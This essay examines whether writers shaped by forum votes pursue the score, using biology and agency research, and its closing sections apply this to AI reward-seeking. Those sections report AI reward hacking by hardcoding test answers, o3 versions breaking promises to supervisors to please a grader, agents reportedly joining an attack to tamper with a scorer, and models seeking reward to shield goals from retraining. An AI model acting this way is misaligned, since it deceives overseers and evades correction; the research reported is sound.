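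A community's size also affects its choices. Large communities judge popularity accurately, but they punish anything slightly worse than the current favourite, including new ideas that need work. Small communities choose more randomly. Suppose 60 per cent of readers would upvote one post and 50 per cent another. If five people vote on each, the less popular post gets more upvotes 26 per cent of the time. With 500 voters on each, this happens less than once in a thousand tries. Gwern compares this to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. If the system is updated after too few examples, it learns from noise, and waiting for too many makes learning slow. The proposed solution is many small communities that try things out and pass their best work on to larger ones.

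This account is weakest at the outer level, for reasons Gwern gives in discussing companies. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and companies have only the first two. A successful company can't copy itself, and a bankruptcy gives a single bit of information about millions of decisions. Forums are similar. If Ana's forum closes, nobody will know whether the formula, the moderators or a rival site was to blame, and whoever starts the next one can copy its software but not its members. Selection among communities should work best on parts that people can copy exactly, such as the rule-enforcing programs on the Minecraft servers that Zhong and colleagues studied.

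Another objection concerns the word "loss", a machine-learning term for a measure of error, which Gwern uses for both an animal's failure to reproduce and the number that a training program calculates. The shared name makes the two sound like the same kind of thing, which the argument needs to establish. When an animal leaves no offspring, its genes become rarer, but nothing inside the animal changes as a result. In training, software uses the number to change the system that produced the output. The term "fitness function" has the same drawback, because it describes a measure's role but not how the measure has its effect.

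On a forum, the software can use a score to select among posts, and writers can learn from the same score. Hiding it from everyone would help to separate these two effects. If the software still counted the votes and sorted the page, selection would continue almost unchanged. Writers could no longer learn from the number, although replies and their posts' positions would still give them some feedback.

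### What the forum wants and what its writers want

Biologists have a similar problem with language about goals. They say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, and Darwin wrote of natural selection "daily and hourly scrutinising" the living world. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha separates these two ways of speaking into type 1 and type 2. Robert Wilson explains in a review of the book that type 1 treats the products of evolution, such as the cactus, as agents with goals, while type 2 treats natural selection itself as an agent with goals. On the Big Biology podcast, in *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha called type 1 good in certain cases and type 2 generally bad.

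"The forum wants outrage" usually treats a process of selection as an agent, as type 2 does, while "its writers want outrage" is about the people whose work that process has favoured. Okasha's cactus has a goal only as a figure of speech, but a writer can want something, so the claim about writers is literally true or false. Either claim can be true without the other. Voters may promote angry posts by people who are sincerely angry about cycle lanes and would be glad to calm down. Or a forum may be full of people trying to provoke outrage, while its voters vote down everything they write.

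Okasha points out that selection steadily improves something only in the simplest cases, where the environment stays the same and the success of a type doesn't depend on how common it is. Treating selection as an agent also suggests that it does so more generally. On a forum, how well a kind of post scores often depends on how common it is. Suppose short guides always score 15. The first long guides score 30, but readers tire of them, and their scores fall by 3 for every 10 per cent of posts that are long guides. If writers move to whichever kind scores better, long guides will spread until they make up half of all posts. Both kinds then score 15, so the average is the same as when nobody wrote long guides. The average is highest, at about 16.9, when long guides make up a quarter of posts, but writers keep switching past that point because long guides still score better than short ones.

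"The forum wants outrage" can also mean that the members together act as a single agent. This would be type 1 thinking applied to a group, which Okasha says requires *unity of purpose*. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of an ant infected with a parasitic fluke. Most of the ant's behaviour helps it to survive, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and the fluke can continue its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did served one goal would misunderstand it. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, notes that the same condition applies in economics, where economists can treat a firm or a household as one decision-maker only if conflict among its members is low.

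Most forums have considerable conflict. Writers compete for the same few places at the top, voters disagree about what belongs there, and moderators remove posts that voters liked. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees and that people remain agents despite a good deal of inner conflict, so requiring low conflict can't sharply separate agents from non-agents. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends talk of agents as useful, provided that we specify who the agent is and what its goal is. People who say that a forum wants outrage seldom specify the agent. For LessWrong in the third quarter of 2019, the agent was the team that ran the site, and its goal was more karma.

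## Goal-directedness: whether writers shaped by a score are pursuing it

A visitor who sees only short, snappy guides on the front page of Ana's cycling forum might reason as follows:

1. Voting favours writing that scores well.
2. The writing that survives looks designed to score well.
3. If writing looks designed to score well, then somebody or something that was aiming at the score produced it.
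4. Therefore the writers are aiming at the score.

The conclusion may be true of some writers, but the argument doesn't establish it.

The first premise is true of the front page, because the ranking rule puts high-scoring posts there, but only partly true of what people write. After being downvoted, commenters on news sites posted more, while people who had asked questions on Stack Overflow became less likely to return.

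The second premise is true of many front pages, but a page can look designed even if nobody designed its posts. Suppose ten features each raise a guide's score, such as a number in the headline or a photograph at the top. The writers give them no thought, so each guide has a 50% chance of having each one. Out of 1,000 guides, about one will have all ten features and about ten more will have nine. If these guides fill the front page, every guide a visitor sees there will lack at most one of the features.

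### Taste buds and screwdrivers

The third premise is false, because a process with no aim can also fit things to a purpose. Evolution is the standard example. Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* that organisms are best thought of as carrying out adaptations, not as trying to spread their genes. Human taste buds favour sugar and fat because both were once scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. Sugar and fat are now plentiful, and overeating can reduce a person's chances of having children, but our taste buds haven't changed. Somebody whose deliberate goal was to spread her genes would eat a cookie only if she was starving.

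Yudkowsky also separates four things that people confuse when they talk about an object's purpose. A screwdriver's cause is a designer who pictured a screw. Its shape, the only one of the four that is in the screwdriver itself, doesn't change to fit the screw, so a Phillips screwdriver won't become a flat one. Its consequence may be a cut hand. Its meaning depends on the user, who may want a weapon or a chisel.

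The same goes for a writer who opens every guide with a question. He may have formed the habit because such guides did well for him last year. The habit affects today's score, which may be low if readers have tired of questions. Today's score can't have caused the habit, because it came afterwards. An expected score could have, but only if the writer expected it.

Selection can still produce real goals. Evolution gave people taste buds that make them want more sweet food after eating some, so it did give them a goal, but that goal is sweet food rather than descendants. Similarly, voting could leave a forum full of people who badly want to explain gear hubs and don't care about points.

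Organisms carry out adaptations, but they don't pursue fitness in the way that a chess program pursues a win by carrying out instructions. The program evaluates positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, so it would choose different moves if its programmers changed what counts as winning. People, by contrast, go on liking sugar after they learn that it no longer helps them to have children.

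Some things that look designed do come from someone with an aim, but that person may not be the writer. If Ben studies the votes and publishes a template for high-scoring guides, Ana may copy it to save time. Her guides will then look designed to score well because Ben designed the template for that purpose.

A high-scoring post is still some evidence that its writer is a score-seeker, if score-seekers are more likely than other people to write such posts. If one writer in ten is a score-seeker, and score-seekers reach the front page three times as often as anyone else, they will write a quarter of the posts there. The visitor should then raise her estimate that any particular front-page writer is a score-seeker from 10 to 25 per cent, which means the writer is still probably not one.

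### Four writers with the same posts

Picture four members who write identical short guides, each scoring about 15:

- The score-seeker writes them because she expects them to score well.
- The respect-seeker wants other cyclists to think well of him, and has found that they like short guides.
- The habit-follower used to write guides of every length. Her short ones did well, and she drifted towards them without thinking about it.
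- The unchanged writer has always written short guides. He is on the front page because the people who wrote long ones gave up.

Their past posts can't tell them apart, but their responses to a change might:

| What changes | Score-seeker | Respect-seeker | Habit-follower | Unchanged writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forum hides scores but still sorts by them | Carries on, or loses interest if she liked seeing the number | Carries on while readers thank him | Carries on | Carries on |
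| The forum announces that short guides can't score above 5 | Switches to long guides that evening | Switches if his readers disappear | Switches after about five low scores | Carries on |
| Professional mechanics join and upvote long guides | Switches once she sees other people's long guides doing well | Depends on whose respect he wants | Changes slowly, after her own scores fall | Carries on |
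| The forum pays a dollar per upvote | Probably writes more | May write less, to avoid looking greedy | No change at first | No change |

Hiding the scores is the least effective way to tell the habit-follower from the score-seeker. Without new scores, the habit-follower's expectations don't change. The score-seeker may also keep writing short guides, because they are still her best guess at what will score well.

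Changing the formula is a better test because it shows how soon each writer responds. A writer who is pursuing the score can change as soon as the new formula is announced, while one who is following habit changes only after several low scores.

Telling the score-seeker from the respect-seeker requires a case on the forum where points and respect conflict. If an easy joke would score 40 but make experienced mechanics groan, and a careful correction would score 3 but earn their thanks, the score-seeker will tell the joke.

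Payment adds a new motive, so people's response to it is a poor guide to what they wanted before. If the unchanged writer is short of money, he may start studying votes for the first time.

### Karma recovery and Good Heart Week

Deolankar, Fong and Sriram found that Reddit users who noticed a loss of karma posted more until they had regained it. Someone who ignored karma, like the unchanged writer, would not have reacted this way, so at least some of these users must have cared about karma in some way or learned to react to losing it.

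Simple reinforcement doesn't fit, because it predicts that users would post less after losing karma. A more specific habit does fit. Most people's karma rises as they post, so a user may have learned that posting makes an unpleasant drop go away, much as a person learns to scratch an itch. A desire for respect also fits, since other members can see a user's karma. So does score-seeking, although a user who wanted as much karma as possible would have no reason to stop after recovering the loss.

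Further experiments could narrow down the explanation. If Reddit hid users' karma from everyone but themselves, those who posted to repair their reputation would no longer have that reason to post. If it announced that new posts would earn no karma for a week, people who were deliberately trying to win karma back would stop at once, while those acting from habit would carry on for a while. But these experiments would only measure how much people post, so they wouldn't show that people had chosen their words to earn karma.

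Gordon Seidoh Worley's account of Good Heart Week rules out more alternative explanations. In *How I Got So Much GHT*, he says that he first asked readers what they would like him to write about and got no suggestions. He then decided to spend one week writing things that were less likely to be new or lasting, in exchange for tokens. He writes that he doesn't normally follow what is popular on LessWrong, "but I can if I want to." He therefore changed what he wrote, and because he decided to do so before anyone had voted on these posts, habit can't explain the change.

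Worley did seek a higher score that week, but only as a means to earn tokens that would offset his promised donation. He also enjoyed the week. He was looking forward to the site returning to normal, so his behaviour that week is no evidence that he had been writing for ordinary karma before it.

All four explanations remain possible for the text of the old drafts that other members published that week. The 600-token limit on earnings in *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)* could have provided another test. Somebody who wanted only the money would have lost interest on reaching it, while somebody who also enjoyed having readers might have kept posting.

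### Whether a writer would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes using this kind of test to define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

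One of their examples is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it goes right and 30 per cent if it goes left. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse knows this, it will start going left.

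The experimenters can also test whether the mouse values being in a particular square for its own sake. They make its chance of getting the cheese the same wherever it ends up, and then change how slippery the ice is. A mouse that wants only the cheese will no longer adjust to the ice, because its position no longer matters.

A forum could run both tests on its writers. In randomly chosen communities, it would first announce a change in what scores well, then record what people write before any votes come in. It would then repeat the change in communities where only the writer can see a post's score, and the score affects neither the post's position nor the writer's karma. A writer who still adapts seems to value the number itself. The respect-seeker would stop adapting, since nobody else would know his score. As a check, the forum could assign some scores at random. Even the score-seeker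 should then ignore changes in the scores, because her writing wouldn't affect them.

The forum experiments by Muchnik's team, Glenski and Weninger, and Jiang don't provide these data. They added votes to particular posts but didn't change which kind of writing earned votes.

The result also depends on how long the researchers wait. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about a change through repeated trials. By that standard, the habit-follower is an agent too, because a few low scores change what she writes. She differs from the score-seeker only in her first few posts after the announcement.

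On Ana's forum, a new formula could fill the front page with different people within a year. Somebody who compared only the front pages would see the writing adapt, even if no writer had changed. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar problem with thermostats. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adjust, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Under the definition, the thermostat is therefore an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues treat AI in the same way. A training process is an agent, but a trained system whose parameters no longer change generally isn't, unless it can still adapt.

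The method could miss a score-seeker who misunderstood the announcement, because the proof that it correctly identifies agents assumes that they always respond optimally.

### How well a goal predicts what people write

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of goal-directedness rather than a yes-or-no test. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The measure compares how well a goal predicts a series of choices with how well random guessing does. To allow for imperfect choices, it assumes that whoever makes them pursues the goal with some fixed degree of reliability and is otherwise as random as possible.

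In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it with probability *p*. Its goal-directedness towards the cheese is

ln 2 + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

A mouse that goes towards the cheese half the time scores 0, one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the score of a mouse that runs away, for anyone who wants to separate the two cases.

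Suppose two writers choose between short and long guides every week. One always picks the kind that scores better, and the other always writes short ones.

| Which kind scores better | Always picks the better-scoring kind | Always writes short guides |
|---|---|---|
| Short guides, every week | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Short or long guides, at random, announced each Monday | 0.69 | 0 |

On a forum where short guides always score better, someone who always writes short guides gets the highest possible value on the measure of goal-directedness, even if they have never looked at a score. What scores well has to keep changing for the measure to distinguish this writer from one who is pursuing the score.

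Succeeding at an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. If a writer always chooses a kind of post that scores well, the value is 2.3 when only one of ten kinds scores well and 0.11 when nine do. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid, where goal-directedness towards the reward fell as they enlarged the area an agent had to reach.

To calculate these values, a forum would need to know how posts that people didn't write would have scored. MacDermott and colleagues state that nobody can compute the measure from observation alone. For headlines, the forum could show the same post under different headlines to random groups of readers, estimate each headline's score in each community, and then see which ones writers choose.

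The choice of goal matters as well. If a writer always writes short guides, we can predict her behaviour perfectly by saying she wants to write short guides, but we can predict a rock's behaviour just as well by saying it wants to lie still. We therefore have to measure goals by something other than the writer's own actions.

Even with perfect data, the measure can't always distinguish the writer who wants a high score from the one who wants respect. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a choice affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, the choice must appear at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the outcome. If cyclists judged one another by score alone, the writer who wants respect would look at least as interested in the score as in respect. The test in which scores lose their consequences could still distinguish the two writers.

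*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. According to the paper, looking inside a system instead of at its behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still have to decide what counts as a goal. It recommends simulating how goal-directed behaviour emerges among many interacting agents. The criticism is fair to the extent that the measured values depend on which goals and situations we choose. But whether a writer switches to long guides on the evening of an announcement doesn't depend on how we define a goal.

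### Whether AI systems pursue their reward

Researchers have had much the same argument about AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a *reward* is the score that training software gives to what a system does, and many textbooks describe the system as trying to maximise it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that this confuses a reward's effect with the trained system's goal. A reward strengthens whatever processes in the system led to it, but it doesn't automatically produce thoughts about rewards.

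In one example, somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its computations are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot might later work out what the button does, but it would have no particular reason to press it. If the robot wants to put rubbish away, it may even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot care about buttons instead.

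Turner considers an objection similar to the visitor's argument, that training should produce systems that pursue reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. He replies that evolution selected for the ability to spread genes but didn't produce animals whose goal is to spread their genes. Selection for reward is also selection for everything that goes with it. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as it favours getting rewards.

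Turner counts a system as a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. He accepts that people care about reward to some extent and that an AI system might too. But he argues that reward is unlikely to be the AI's main goal, a claim he later limited to *model-free* methods, which strengthen successful behaviour without using a model of the world to plan ahead.

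Gwern, whose account of nested optimisation processes also covers forums, objects that a model-free method can produce a system that plans for reward. Suppose a simple network is trained to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network will keep pulling the left one until further training changes it, like a writer who doesn't adapt to a new ranking formula. But a network that can remember its recent rewards, trained while the rewarded lever keeps changing, can learn to follow the reward. It will switch levers after several failures in a row, even if its parameters no longer change.

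The *behavioural selection model*, a framework from 2025, allows for both views. It treats an AI system as a mixture of motives and habits, each of which gains influence when the behaviour it causes gets a high reward. Several mixtures could do equally well in training. A system might seek reward, or it might have a long-term goal and seek reward only so that training doesn't change that goal. It might also have several narrower motives, such as passing tests when it writes code and pleasing the user when it chats. Which mixture develops then depends on other factors, including what the system learned from human text beforehand and how easily its network can represent each motive.

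The framework also suggests a test in which developers credibly offer a system a high reward for harmful behaviour. A system that wants reward now would accept, even though it knows they will retrain it as a result, while one that wants to keep its influence would refuse. Similarly, someone on Ana's forum who collects karma to become a moderator would turn down 100 points for a post that would get her banned.

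AI systems exploit flaws in how developers score them, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers to a test instead of solving the problem. Turner has since argued that this doesn't prove they value reward, because finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from trying to raise the reward itself. A system that writes about getting a high reward may be using the phrase loosely, imitating what it has read about AI, or pursuing another goal that reward helps it reach. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts. But he also cites an experiment by Anthropic in which its model Claude almost never altered its own reward function in about 33,000 trials, despite training that nudged it to do so.

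Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran the AI version of the announcement test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. When a model is told what its *grader*, the program that scores it, prefers, it sometimes recognises this as a test and answers accordingly. The team therefore gave copies of each version further training on thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other reversed these preferences.

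The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The team also varied beliefs about harmless details of programming style. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

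The documents had to describe two conflicting preferences because of a problem in earlier trials. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favoured a certain programming style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a writer who wants respect and hears that short guides score well may conclude that readers like them.

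This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes its grader wants. It doesn't refute Turner, because the late version broke its promise in order to complete the task, and his test requires choosing reward *without* completing the task. Højmark and colleagues also deliberately define reward-seeking to include both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it for some further purpose. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The reason they gave most often was that they wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by the research organisations METR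 and Redwood Research.

### What forums add to the dispute

Forums make it easier to see why high scores are weak evidence of score-seeking, because all four writers are familiar kinds of people. The respect-seeker plans ahead and responds to his readers, but he wants respect, which usually goes along with a high score and sometimes conflicts with it. An AI system that wants to help its users could be in the same position, a possibility that debates about AI can miss by assuming that a system either pursues reward or just follows habits.

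Some high-scoring behaviour may predate the scoring, as it does for the writer who never changed. The nearest equivalent in an AI system is a tendency that the model picked up from human text and that later training only makes more frequent.

Forum researchers could also borrow Højmark and colleagues' method of setting two preferences against each other, without inventing any documents. Some communities presumably upvote one kind of post and thank people for another. In such a community, researchers could tell a random half of new members what earns votes and the other half what earns thanks, then give everyone the missing information a week later. Members who changed style on learning what earns votes would probably be seeking a higher score, and those who changed on learning what earns thanks would probably care more about readers' gratitude.

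We can't learn from forums how often training produces systems that pursue reward, because people's responses to votes differ too much from the way training changes a model. Even if a survey found that half of all forum writers were score-seekers, we would learn almost nothing about o3. Researchers can also make two copies of a model, give them opposite beliefs about what scores well, and compare what they write, which they can't do with a person like Ana. Experiments on the models themselves are therefore much better evidence on this question than forums are.
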